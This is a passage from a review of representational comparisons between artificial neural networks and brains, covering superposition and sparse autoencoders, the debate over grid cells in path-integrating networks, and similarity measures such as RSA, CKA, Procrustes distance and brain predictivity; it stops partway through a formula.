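All these comparisons assume that one unit stands for one feature, as one neuron might, but many units respond to several features with no obvious connection. For example, a unit may respond strongly to parts of both cats and cars. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units.

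Features can share units if they are rarely present together. For example, a network can store three features in two units by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read out a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and sets negative sums to zero. If only the first feature is present, the activity is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both appear at half strength. This error has little effect on a network whose images seldom contain both features. But anyone measuring only the second unit would find that its activity rises for the second feature, falls below its resting level for the third and does not change for the first.

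Two networks can then represent the same features while their units look unrelated. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate how much this lowers a score based on pairing up units. If both networks contain exactly the same features, but each unit of one carries a single feature and each unit of the other mixes n independent features equally, the best pairs correlate at only 1/√n, or 0.58 with three features per unit.

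Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* to try to undo the mixing. Each one converts a layer's activity into a longer list of numbers called latents, most of them zero, and reconstructs the original activity from that list. The objective is essentially the one Olshausen and Field used, applied to a network's activity instead of a photograph. Olshausen and Field had already pointed out that their method could use more filters than the input has dimensions, and *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examines this case further. Longon and colleagues use a version that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents instead of penalising activity. Researchers often find latents easier to interpret than units.

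To test whether replacing units with latents recovers shared features, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to reproduce 64 artificial features, each present 10% of the time, with only 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights, yet their shared features were arranged quite differently across units, and almost no unit had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. Using latents instead of units raised the matching score sharply in the networks with 16 and 32 units. The score fell in those with 8 units, perhaps because the two networks were too small to represent many of the same features.

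The gains were less consistent in full-sized image classifiers. Latents matched better than units in both layers tested in a vision transformer, but in ResNet-50 they matched better in a late layer and worse in an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the simpler features in intermediate layers may already be represented by individual units, in which case the autoencoder mostly adds errors. If so, comparing single units is reasonable for edges or frequency boundaries but not for the more complex features of late layers. However, one layer of one network is weak evidence for a general rule.

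Latents also predicted human brain activity better than units did. Longon and colleagues fitted weighted combinations of each to fMRI responses in higher visual areas as people viewed photographs. In one representative subject, latents improved predictions by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer, and results were similar in three other people. The autoencoders never received brain data, so they could not have learned to fit it. However, nobody knows the true features of these networks, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have constructed new representations instead of separating existing ones.

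A sparse result is also weak evidence of real features because the procedure can produce sparsity without training. In Olshausen and Field's 1996 model, the procedure pushes coefficients towards zero, so they looked sparse even with random, untrained filters. Their kurtosis, a measure of how strongly values pile up near zero with a few large exceptions, was 7.0 before training and 20 afterwards. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 or 0, depending on the convention. Only the increase during training can reflect anything learned from photographs. Longon and colleagues include a similar control by comparing trained autoencoders with random ones.

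Superposition affects the pairing of units, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives how it also lowers scores from representational similarity analysis and linear regression. A simple rotation, like the one between the two invented networks in the first section, need not affect those scores, but squeezing many features into fewer units can also change the distances between stimuli.

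### Are the axes arbitrary?

If a network can spread features over its units in any way, the tuning of a single unit might be an accident. In geometric terms, each unit is an axis along which researchers measure the population's activity. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ask in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* whether some axes are *privileged*, meaning that they recur across systems.

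One can test this by matching units one to one, then rotating one population at random and matching again. In the invented example, two copies of network A match perfectly, with a correlation of 1. Rotating one copy into network B lowers the correlation of the best pairs to 0.71. If real populations match better before rotation than after, their axes aren't arbitrary. In a 2024 preprint, Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams and colleagues reported such consistent axes in both brains and trained networks, for vision and hearing, and found that the networks' axes partly aligned with the brain's. The human evidence comes largely from brain scans, so a shared axis there may not be the tuning of any single cell.

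One likely cause of specialised units is the function that sets negative sums to zero, because it acts on each unit separately. Applied to network A, it turns the four stimuli into (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so they all remain distinct. Applied to network B, it turns both the face on the right and the house on the right into (0, 0), so the next layer receives the same input for both. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* tests whether such constraints make some axes better for a task, by training networks to classify small photographs while pushing their axes towards or away from those of a reference network. Robinson (2025) lists sparse coding and wiring costs among the other proposed causes.

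Privileged axes are compatible with superposition, because a recurring axis doesn't have to represent a single concept. As Longon and colleagues point out, separate networks could arrive at similar mixtures of features. Their small networks didn't, but it is not yet known whether large networks or brains do, or whether brains use superposition at all. A unit that matches a neuron could therefore share either one feature or a mixture with it. A high correlation on photographs can't distinguish these cases if the features in the mixture rarely appear apart, but drawn stimuli that vary one feature at a time, like those used for the high-low frequency detectors, could distinguish them.

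## Grid cells and the dispute over where they come from

Several different objectives produce edge filters, but grid cells seemed more closely linked to a particular task. In 2018 two groups reported grid-like units in networks they had trained to track position by path integration. If networks develop grid cells because this task requires them, the task might also explain why brains have them. Critics call this the path integration hypothesis.

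The regular lattice is only part of what such a hypothesis has to explain. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, list four properties of the brain's grid code:

- Each cell fires at the points of a hexagonal lattice (the same thing as a triangular one, since every point has six nearest neighbours).
- Grid cells come in *modules*. Within a module, all lattices have the same spacing and orientation, and are shifted copies of one another.
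- A rodent has a handful of modules, each with a different spacing. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.
- Alongside the pure grid cells are *conjunctive cells*, which fire at lattice points only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

### Networks trained to track position

The basic experiment is much the same in all these studies. A simulated animal wanders around a square room, and a recurrent network receives the animal's velocity at each time step. Backpropagation trains the network to output the animal's position, either as a pair of coordinates or as the activity of simulated *place cells*, which are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is at one or several locations.

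Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei (2018) trained their networks to output coordinates and let unit activity be negative as well as positive. Some units developed grids, though these were often square, and others developed stripes. In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a more complex network to reproduce the activity of place cells, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) response around its preferred location. The grid-like units were in a layer after the recurrent one, and dropout randomly switched off half of that layer's units at each training step.

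Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) re-examined both results in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. In Banino's network, only a few units had high grid scores, and overall the units scored no higher than smoothed random noise. The network also lost track of position when the simulated animal walked past where a wall had stood during training.

Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular grids from a simpler recurrent network of 4,096 units. Besides choosing the task, they gave the target place cells a *centre-surround* shape, with excitation near the preferred location and inhibition in a ring around it. Each unit turned negative sums into zero, so its activity could not be negative. A penalty kept the recurrent weights small, which helped the network to keep tracking position outside the training room. Many units developed clear hexagonal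 grids. Comparison networks whose activity could be negative had lower average grid scores at every strength of the weight penalty.

They also varied the shape of the place cells and whether activity or weights could be negative in three quite different networks. Broad place cells without a surround produced square grids, and adding a surround produced irregular patterns. Hexagonal grids appeared when the place cells had a surround and either activity or weights could not be negative. One of the three networks had no recurrent connections and did not path-integrate, yet it produced the same patterns under the same conditions.

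### How the grid score works

To score a unit, researchers first calculate its *rate map*, which is its average activity at each location. They then slide a copy of the map over the original and record how well the two correlate at each displacement. For a hexagonal grid, the resulting picture (the autocorrelogram) has a peak at the centre and six more in a ring around it. Finally, they rotate this ring and correlate it with itself. A hexagonal ring matches after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees, but not after 30, 90 or 150. The usual score is

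grid score = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

where r is the correlation after each turn. For example, if r is 0.8 and 0.7 at 60 and 120 degrees, and −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4 at the other three angles, the score is 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. A square grid matches itself after 90 degrees, so it scores badly here and needs a separate 90-degree score.

The score measures symmetry, not repetition, so a single three-cornered blob can also get a high score. An autocorrelogram always looks the same after half a turn, so the blob's three-fold symmetry becomes six-fold. Smoothed noise also produces some high scores by chance. A count of "grid cells" therefore depends on the cut-off and means little unless the scores are compared with those of noise maps.

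### Why a hexagonal lattice can form

The theory dates from Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. It sets aside how a network integrates velocity and deals with a smaller problem, which is to find the rate map that best reconstructs the place cells' activity. The 2023 paper writes this as

minimise ‖P − g gᵀP‖² + σ(g), subject to gᵀg = 1

Here P is a table of every place cell's activity at every location, g is the rate map of one hidden unit, and σ(g) is a penalty on negative activity. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the condition at the end fixes the overall size of g.

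The reconstruction error depends on how similar the place-cell activity is at any two locations. If the place cells' firing fields all have the same shape and cover the room evenly, this similarity depends only on the displacement between the locations. The candidate rate maps are then approximately plane waves, stripes of activity that rise and fall in one direction. A wave reconstructs the targets well if the similarity curve has a strong component at that wave's frequency.

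The shape of the place cells determines which frequency is strongest. In a one-dimensional example, suppose the similarity curve is a Gaussian bump of height 1 and width 1, minus a broader one of height 0.3 and width 2. Up to a constant factor, its strength at frequency k is

exp(−k²/2) − 0.6 exp(−2k²)

This is 0.4 at zero frequency, where activity is the same everywhere, and rises to 0.56 for a wave that repeats about every 8.2 units of distance. Without the broad bump, only the first term remains, and it is largest at zero frequency. A plain Gaussian therefore favours uniform activity, while an inhibitory surround can favour a repeating pattern.

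In a two-dimensional room, waves of the favoured frequency can run in any direction, and they all reconstruct the targets equally well. Any mixture of these waves works just as well, which explains the irregular patterns in networks whose activity can be negative. In a room that is small compared with the pattern, only a few waves fit, mostly parallel to the walls, and their mixtures form square grids.

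The penalty on negative activity breaks the tie. Compare three patterns with the same average squared activity:

| Pattern | Waves | Lowest activity |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | One | −1.41 |
| Square grid | Two, at right angles | −2.00 |
| Hexagonal grid | Three, 60 degrees apart | −1.22 |

The hexagonal grid has the shallowest troughs because its three waves can all peak at the same place but can't all reach their lowest point at the same place. Sorscher and colleagues prove that the penalty favours sets of three waves whose frequencies, drawn as arrows, add up to zero. The favoured waves have arrows of equal length, so the three arrows must point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which makes the waves form a hexagonal lattice.

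This derivation starts from the place cells and does not involve path integration. The surround that produces the lattice is one of the supplied ingredients listed earlier, because the researchers chose it as part of the target.

### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often path integration leads to grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated room of 2.2 by 2.2 metres, varying the type of recurrent network, the units' activation function, the training algorithm and the target. They counted a network as having learned the task if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold, such as 0.8.

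Most networks learned the task, but few had possible grid cells. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so this should if anything overstate how common grids are. The outcome depended mainly on the target:

| Target | Grid cells |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, Cartesian or polar | No |
| Gaussian place cells | No |
| Place cells shaped as a difference of Gaussians | Rarely |
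| Place cells shaped as a difference of softmaxes, with a suitable width | Yes |
| The same, with varied widths and several fields per cell | No |

A softmax divides each place cell's bump by the sum over all place cells. Subtracting a broad softmax from a narrow one gives a tall centre and a shallow surround. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the earlier papers reported subtracting two Gaussians of equal height, but their code subtracted softmaxes. Two Gaussians of equal height instead cancel exactly at the cell's preferred location, and networks trained on their difference had no grids.

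With other heights, the theory predicts lattices for a limited range of differences of Gaussians. The researchers found no lattices outside this range, as predicted, but most networks within it scored no better than smoothed noise. In a dense search of the range, one of 1,086 runs did as well as the softmax networks, and two more runs with that run's settings but different random seeds did poorly.

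The last row of the table matters most for biology because real place cells have fields of different sizes, and many have more than one. Networks trained to produce such cells tracked position as accurately as before but did not develop grid cells.

The successful networks also lacked some of the brain's structure. Almost all had a single module, and the width of the target place cells set its spacing. Researchers can get nearly any spacing by choosing that width, so the model does not predict the spacing.

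### The reply and the rejoinder

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that these results are consistent with their theory. They maintain that hexagonal grids appear robustly where the theory predicts them and nowhere else.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that fragility was never their main objection. They object that researchers chose an unlikely target that produces grids, then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration. They point out that even a simple autoencoder, a network that only reproduces its input, can develop grids from these targets without receiving any velocity information.

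The rejoinder also contests the theory's accuracy, with new experiments:

- *Gaussian targets.* Sorscher and colleagues had released code that produced square lattices from Gaussian place cells. It used a more complex network with 50% dropout, like Banino's. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, or changed the learning rate or training algorithm, the lattices disappeared but the network still tracked position well.
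- *Non-negative activity.* According to the theory, banning negative activity favours hexagonal grids over square ones. In the trained networks it raised the hexagonal scores, but it raised the square scores by more, and some units had clearly square maps.
- *Target width.* The reply had shown stable results for place-cell widths of 11 to 13 cm. Over a range of 8 to 20 cm, grids came and went, even in networks with the same 4,096 units.

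The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that networks can path-integrate without hexagonal grids, that the shape of the target matters, and that the standard model forms only one module. The 2023 theory paper itself includes a network that forms grids without path integration. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the task alone produces grid cells.

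The two groups disagree about how reliably grids form within the predicted range, and about whether Gaussian targets can produce lattices without special additions. More experiments could settle both questions. Their dispute over emphasis is harder to settle. Sorscher and colleagues call their additions "simple biologically plausible constraints", while Schaeffer and colleagues think the target builds in the answer.

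Neuroscientists can partly test plausibility, however, by recording from place cells. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, 2023) used such recordings to test two of the theory's assumptions, that individual place cells have a centre-surround shape and that the population represents all parts of a room alike. Neither looked likely to be true. This seems more damaging to the theory than sensitivity to settings, because evolution could have found a narrow range of settings but could not have used place cells that animals don't have.

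### Which properties need which ingredients

Dorrell and Whittington take a similar view of the settings. They consider the lack of evidence for centre-surround place cells a more serious problem, but still conclude that grid cells serve path integration. Their argument depends more on the other properties of the grid code than on the lattice.

| Property | What models need to produce it |
|---|---|
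| Hexagonal lattice | A suitable measure of how well the code represents position, plus limits such as non-negative activity |
| Shifted copies with the same orientation | The above, plus path integration |
| Several modules | The above, with a nonlinear measure of how well the code separates positions |
| Conjunctive cells that update position | No trained model reproduces this |

The first row covers *efficient coding*, the idea that neurons represent something as well as possible with few resources. In many such models, the best code for position when neurons are plentiful consists of place cells rather than grid cells. Models that do produce hexagonal lattices, such as the reconstruction problem above, tend to produce two sets of grids rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other, which neuroscientists don't find in animals.

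Judged on efficiency alone, a module is a strange design. If a cell fires at two locations one lattice spacing apart, its activity doesn't distinguish them, and neither does the activity of any other cell in the module, because all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation. Rotating some of the lattices would remove many of these ambiguities.

The same repetition is useful for path integration. If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north, whichever of the first cell's firing locations the animal started from. The network can therefore learn one rule for each movement and apply it everywhere. With irregular firing fields, it would need separate rules for different places. When researchers add path integration to efficient-coding models, the grids line up.

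Combining several modules can remove the remaining confusion between positions. On a line, a module that repeats every three steps and another that repeats every four can together distinguish twelve positions with seven cells in total. Reading out a position requires detecting a particular combination of cells, which a simple weighted sum can't do in general.

Most models do not benefit from such combinations, because their objectives reward further separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington instead favour an objective that measures the confusion between two positions as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their activity patterns. With σ at 1, increasing d from 0 to 1 reduces the confusion by 0.39, while increasing it from 3 to 4 reduces it by only 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on positions that are still hard to distinguish. The review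 identifies only two models that derive several aligned modules as the best solution. One is by Dorrell and colleagues. The other is a network trained by a group that includes Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, who criticised the earlier grid-forming networks.

Both models use a separate set of recurrent weights for each movement. They don't represent how neurons carry the velocity signal, so they can't produce conjunctive cells. In older, hand-designed models, conjunctive cells update the position estimate. Each receives input from one grid cell and passes activity to another whose lattice is shifted in the direction of travel. Recordings from animals suggest that connections in the brain follow this pattern.

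In the reviews that eLife published with the article, all three reviewers thought that Dorrell and Whittington had overstated the experimental evidence for path integration. In the most precise experiment, removing a type of receptor from mice disrupted their grid cells and impaired path integration, but left other spatial cells intact. One reviewer noted that this result can still be interpreted in other ways. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims, though they still thought that the combined evidence favoured path integration.

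Another objection, from a reviewer, is that researchers who adjust both the task and the biological constraints until grids appear can't draw strong conclusions about either. A model can test whether a task explains grid cells if the constraints are known, or help identify the constraints if the task is known. Dorrell and Whittington reject this division because almost every theory has settings to fit. They ask instead whether the fitted model is useful. But a model's usefulness is hard to judge from the feature it was fitted to, so the reviewer's warning has some force when the grid pattern is the only evidence.

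The reviews also question how closely the grids within a module match. Recordings show small differences in their spacing and orientation, and a single cell's firing fields differ in peak rate. The grids in Sorscher and colleagues' network vary in a roughly similar way. If this variation is useful to the animal, a perfectly regular module may be the wrong target for a model.

### Grid and place cells from one objective

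Wang, Morris and colleagues (May 2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a recurrent network to predict what a simulated animal would sense next. The network received the current sensory input with noise and missing parts, the animal's speed, and how far it had turned. It never received the animal's location or any place-cell activity, even as a training target.

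Of the network's 2,048 units, 80% could only excite other units and 20% could only inhibit them, in keeping with Dale's law. Half of the units received outside input. After training, 307 units resembled place cells and 58 resembled grid cells. Most of the grid-like units were in the half without outside input. When the researchers removed the Dale's law constraint, the number of grid-like units in that half fell to 3. When they allowed each unit a learned bias, which can lower activity without inhibition from other units, no grid-like units remained.

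The 58 grid-like units are about 3% of the network, at a grid-score cut-off of 0.3. Across ten random seeds, the number of grid-like units averaged 30, with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units stayed close to 299. At a cut-off of 0.1, 542 units in the main network counted as periodic. Wang and colleagues used this lower cut-off when they varied noise, memory and missing input over 1,000 training configurations and concluded that the two cell types robustly coexist. The result is much more secure for place cells than for grid cells.

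Grid-like units also appeared when the network received no motion signal, although it could still infer movement from changes between successive inputs. The researchers had arranged for nearby locations to produce similar input, so the data already contained the layout of the room. Like most earlier models, the network formed a single module.

The model's behaviour in new surroundings is more informative than the number of grid-like units. When training moved to a maze of narrow corridors, the grids broke up from corridor to corridor, as they do in rodents, and recovered in the open room. The model's place cells kept their locations in the maze. The published results of the original experiment do not include place cells in the maze, so this is a prediction that could be wrong.

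### Which units carry path integration

A grid-like unit in a path-integrating network does not necessarily contribute to path integration. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues tested this by removing units from a trained network (*Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, 2023).

They trained a recurrent network in several environments and rearranged the target place cells at random in each, as the brain does when an animal enters a new place. They then looked for units whose joint activity formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A repeating code for position has this shape because moving far enough in either of two directions brings the activity back to where it started. One group kept the same torus in every environment. Most of its units had striped rate maps, not hexagonal ones.

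Removing the striped units disrupted path integration, but the network could still path integrate without the units with high grid scores. In the 2022 preprint of the study, Schøyen and colleagues report that removing units chosen by grid score had about as little effect as removing units chosen at random.

Dorrell and Whittington describe a likely explanation from Chu and colleagues. The network splits two-dimensional movement into one-dimensional problems, and a group of striped units tracks position along each direction. The grid-like units combine these signals into the pattern that the place-cell target favours. The grid-like units would then be a product of path integration rather than the mechanism behind it.

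In the trained network, someone looking only at the rate maps would have misidentified which units mattered. This doesn't show that grid cells play no part in an animal's brain, and the evidence from connections and from the mouse experiment suggests that they do play one.

### From task to feature, and from feature to task

Researchers have used grid cells in trained networks to support two inferences. In the first, they infer a feature from a task: an animal needs to path-integrate, so it should have grid cells. Most of the 11,000 networks are counterexamples, and so is the model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, which path-integrates without grid cells. A task usually has many solutions, and which one a network reaches depends on its other constraints and its training procedure, both of which differ from a brain's.

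Schaeffer and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone would have predicted grid cells from such networks before neuroscientists discovered them. They contrast these networks with the hand-designed models, which led researchers to predict that the relationships between grid cells would stay the same across environments and behavioural states, including sleep. Experiments later confirmed this prediction.

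The other inference, from a feature back to its task, also fails, because different objectives can produce the same feature. The brain and networks trained on path integration both have grid cells, but that doesn't show that the brain's grid cells are for path integration. Hexagonal grids also appear in networks that only reconstruct place-cell activity, with no movement to integrate.

The second inference is stronger when the feature is more specific. Many objectives produce a hexagonal lattice, but the efficient-coding models in Dorrell and Whittington's review produce aligned, shifted copies of it only when they include path integration. These copies are therefore a better reason than the lattice itself to connect grid cells with path integration, although this holds only for the objectives researchers have tried.

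## Scores that compare whole populations of units and neurons

A grid score describes one unit at a time. Researchers compare a whole layer of a network with a whole brain area by calculating a *similarity score*, which measures how alike the two populations' responses to the same inputs are. They often use such scores to support claims that one network is "more brain-like" than another, and there are several ways to calculate them.

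### Two populations without a pairing

A layer can have many thousands of units, while one much-used set of monkey recordings covers 168 sites. Nobody knows which unit should correspond to which site, or whether any does. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which introduced the method of that name, describes this lack of a known correspondence as an obstacle to testing network models against brain activity.

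Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that renumbering the units in one of two identical networks reorders the columns in its table of responses. Comparing the two tables column by column would then show a large difference, even though the networks are the same.

The methods below all start from two tables of responses, X and Y, each with one row per stimulus and one column per unit or recording site. They differ in which changes to a table leave the score unchanged.

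### How each score works

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method from the first section, correlates the two populations' distances between stimuli and ignores which unit carries which signal. The usual distance between stimuli i and j is

D_ij = 1 − r(x_i, x_j)

where r is the correlation, across units, between the responses to the two stimuli. With 100 stimuli, there are 4,950 such distances. Some researchers use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances, and others use an ordinary correlation, which also depends on their relative sizes.

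Linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) first subtracts each column's average, then calculates

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one population and every member of the other, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that CKA is equivalent to comparing two tables of similarities between stimuli, so it is closely related to RSA. Rotations, reflections and changes in overall scale don't affect the score. The directions in which activity varies most have the most influence on it.

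*Procrustes distance* rotates or reflects one centred table until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures what is left:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖

where Q can be any rotation or reflection. If the populations differ in size, researchers can first pad the smaller table with zeros. The distance depends on overall scale, but an angular version does not. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes it as the angle between the two tables after removing rotations and reflections. If Q can only renumber units, the method becomes a strict one-to-one pairing, which is sensitive to single-unit tuning. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends such pairing to populations of different sizes.

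*Linear prediction* is the most permissive method. It fits a table of weights B that turns the model's activity X into the recorded activity Y, often by ridge regression, which minimises

‖XB − Y‖² + α‖B‖²

The second term keeps the weights small. The researchers then apply B to new stimuli, and *brain predictivity* is how well the result matches the recordings. With a small α, the score is unaffected by rotation and by most stretching of individual units. Features that the model has and the brain lacks don't affect it either, because B can give them a weight of zero. The score therefore depends on which system is used to predict the other. If a model represents colour and shape equally strongly and a brain area represents only colour, the model can predict the area perfectly, but the area can predict only half of the variation in the model.

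### Three stimuli and two units

Suppose three stimuli give two units the responses (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Rotating these responses by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). The Euclidean distances between them are still 1.41, 1 and 1, but the units' preferences have changed. The first unit, which responded equally to the first and third stimuli, now prefers the first. The second unit, which responded equally to the second and third, now prefers the third.

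The table compares the original population with the rotated one, and then with a copy in which the second unit's responses are ten times as large. The Procrustes value is the cosine of the remaining angle, so in every row 1 means a perfect match.

| Method | Rotated by 45 degrees | One unit's responses multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of the best-paired units | 0.68 | 1.00 |
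| RSA with Euclidean distances | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Linear prediction, fitted to all three stimuli | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only pairing detects the rotation, except that RSA can also detect it when it uses the correlation distance, which subtracts each stimulus's average across units, because rotation changes that average. RSA, CKA and Procrustes detect the stretching, even though it leaves each unit's preferences unchanged.

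Replacing the second unit with 100 identical copies would lower the RSA and CKA scores by exactly as much as multiplying its responses by ten. This matters for recordings because an electrode may sample one kind of neuron far more often than another. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated features, unequal scaling and biased measurement among the things that change raw RSA and CKA scores.

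### Held-out data and noise ceilings

The perfect scores for linear prediction in the table are meaningless. The fit has two weights and a constant for each predicted unit, which is enough to reproduce any three values, so an unrelated population would also have scored 1.00. Kornblith and colleagues prove a more general result. If a score is unchanged by every reversible linear transformation, it will be the same for all populations that have at least as many units as there are stimuli.

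This is why researchers fit the weights on some stimuli and test them on others. The layer should also be chosen without using the test stimuli, because the best of 50 layers will score well partly by luck. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), for example, selects the best layer for each brain region on the training stimuli and reports that layer's score on the test stimuli.

CKA has no weights to fit, but it can also be misleading when there are few stimuli. In a very large population, random responses to different stimuli are all nearly the same distance apart, so two unrelated populations appear similar. With independent random responses, raw linear CKA is about p/(p + n) for p units in each population and n stimuli, which gives 0.9 for 900 units and 100 stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses biases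 in these measures. Shape distances also need many stimuli. In a test by Williams and colleagues, the distance between convolutional layers was still growing as they added images, even when they reached all 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set.

Even a perfect model would score below 1 on brain data, because a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. The *noise ceiling* is an estimate of the best score any model could get. Suppose researchers show a set of pictures many times, split the showings into two halves, and average a neuron's responses to each picture within each half. If the two sets of averages correlate at 0.64, a model that predicted the neuron's true average responses would correlate with either set at √0.64 = 0.8. A model with a correlation of 0.6 would then reach 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the ceiling. For RSA, researchers often estimate the ceiling from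 how well one person's table of distances agrees with the average of the other people's tables.

The ceiling is an estimate and can be wrong. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 in V4, a mid-level visual area, and 0.88 in inferotemporal cortex (IT), using the best-fitting layer of a convolutional network for each area. The standard deviation for V4 is 0.30, so some corrected values were probably above 1. A model that scores near the ceiling may also still have large errors that these recordings, for these pictures, are too noisy to reveal.

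### How far the scores agree

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same design but different random starting weights, then tested how well several scores could be used to match each layer to the corresponding layer in another network. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with CKA and 45.4% with linear regression. This is strong evidence for using CKA to compare networks of this kind, but weaker evidence against brain predictivity, because the regression was scored on the same images used to fit it. In transformers, all the scores did reasonably well.

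On brain data, CKA and RSA often lead to similar conclusions. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) computed both across regions of the cortex, and the results correlated at 0.91. However, CKA gave relatively higher scores to a region at the side of the visual cortex and lower ones to early visual areas. The paper attributes this to CKA's emphasis on the few directions in which activity varies most. A claim about one region could therefore still depend on the choice of score.

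*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) applies a range of scores, from soft matching to linear prediction, and merges their results into a consensus that gives more weight to relationships that several scores support. A consensus helps when the scores have different weaknesses. But CKA, Procrustes and Euclidean RSA are all unaffected by rotation, so high scores on all three provide no more information about single-unit tuning than a high score on one.

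These scores constrain what another system could read out. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised populations sets upper and lower limits on the average difference between their linear readouts. But this average covers many possible readouts, and an animal may depend on one in particular. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) criticises similarity analysis in neuroscience on the related ground that two populations can match in what can be decoded from them without matching in how they encode it.

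### Brain-Score and the link with accuracy

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the responses of neurons in higher visual cortex. This suggested that engineers who worked only on accuracy would also produce better models of the brain. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public benchmark that made this trend easy to follow. It fits a regression from a network's activity to neural recordings and ranks networks by how well they predict the recordings.

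The link between task performance and neural prediction weakened as networks improved. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, review evidence that many modern architectures and training methods predict neural responses about equally well. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) makes a stronger claim in its title, about IT in particular. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) extends the argument beyond one brain area.

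A plateau could mean that all good networks have learned the same brain-like representation, or that the benchmark can't distinguish between representations. The second explanation looks more likely, because Canatar and colleagues cite other tests that separate the networks, including how the networks respond to corrupted pictures and how well they match people's judgements of object similarity.

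### Does dimensionality explain the scores?

If architecture and training task matter less than expected, something else must explain why some layers predict the brain better than others. One candidate is *effective dimensionality*, the number of directions in which a layer's activity varies substantially. With λ_i as the variance along the i-th principal component, it is

ED = (Σλ_i)² ÷ Σλ_i²

Three equal variances give an ED of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

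Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured this in 568 layers, mostly from ResNets trained on different tasks and images. Layers with higher ED predicted monkey IT better. The relationship also held for the same layer across differently trained networks, so neither depth nor the number of units could account for it. Human fMRI data from an object-selective area showed a similar relationship, but data from monkey V1 did not.

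The way regression works partly explains this result, which is surprising if one expects good visual representations to discard everything except the object's identity. A model with many strong dimensions is more likely to contain the ones the brain uses, and the fitted weights can pick those out and ignore the rest. Elmoznino and Bonner say that high-dimensional networks should predict a brain area better even if the area's code is low-dimensional. But they also found the relationship with RSA, which has no fitted weights, so flexible fitting is not the whole explanation. High-dimensional layers were also better at learning 50 new object categories from 50 pictures each.

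Canatar and colleagues, however, found that effective dimensionality correlated poorly with prediction error in 516 layers from 32 networks. Their theory explains why it can. It splits the error on new stimuli, after training on p of them, into one part for each principal component:

error = Σ_i W_i E_i(p)

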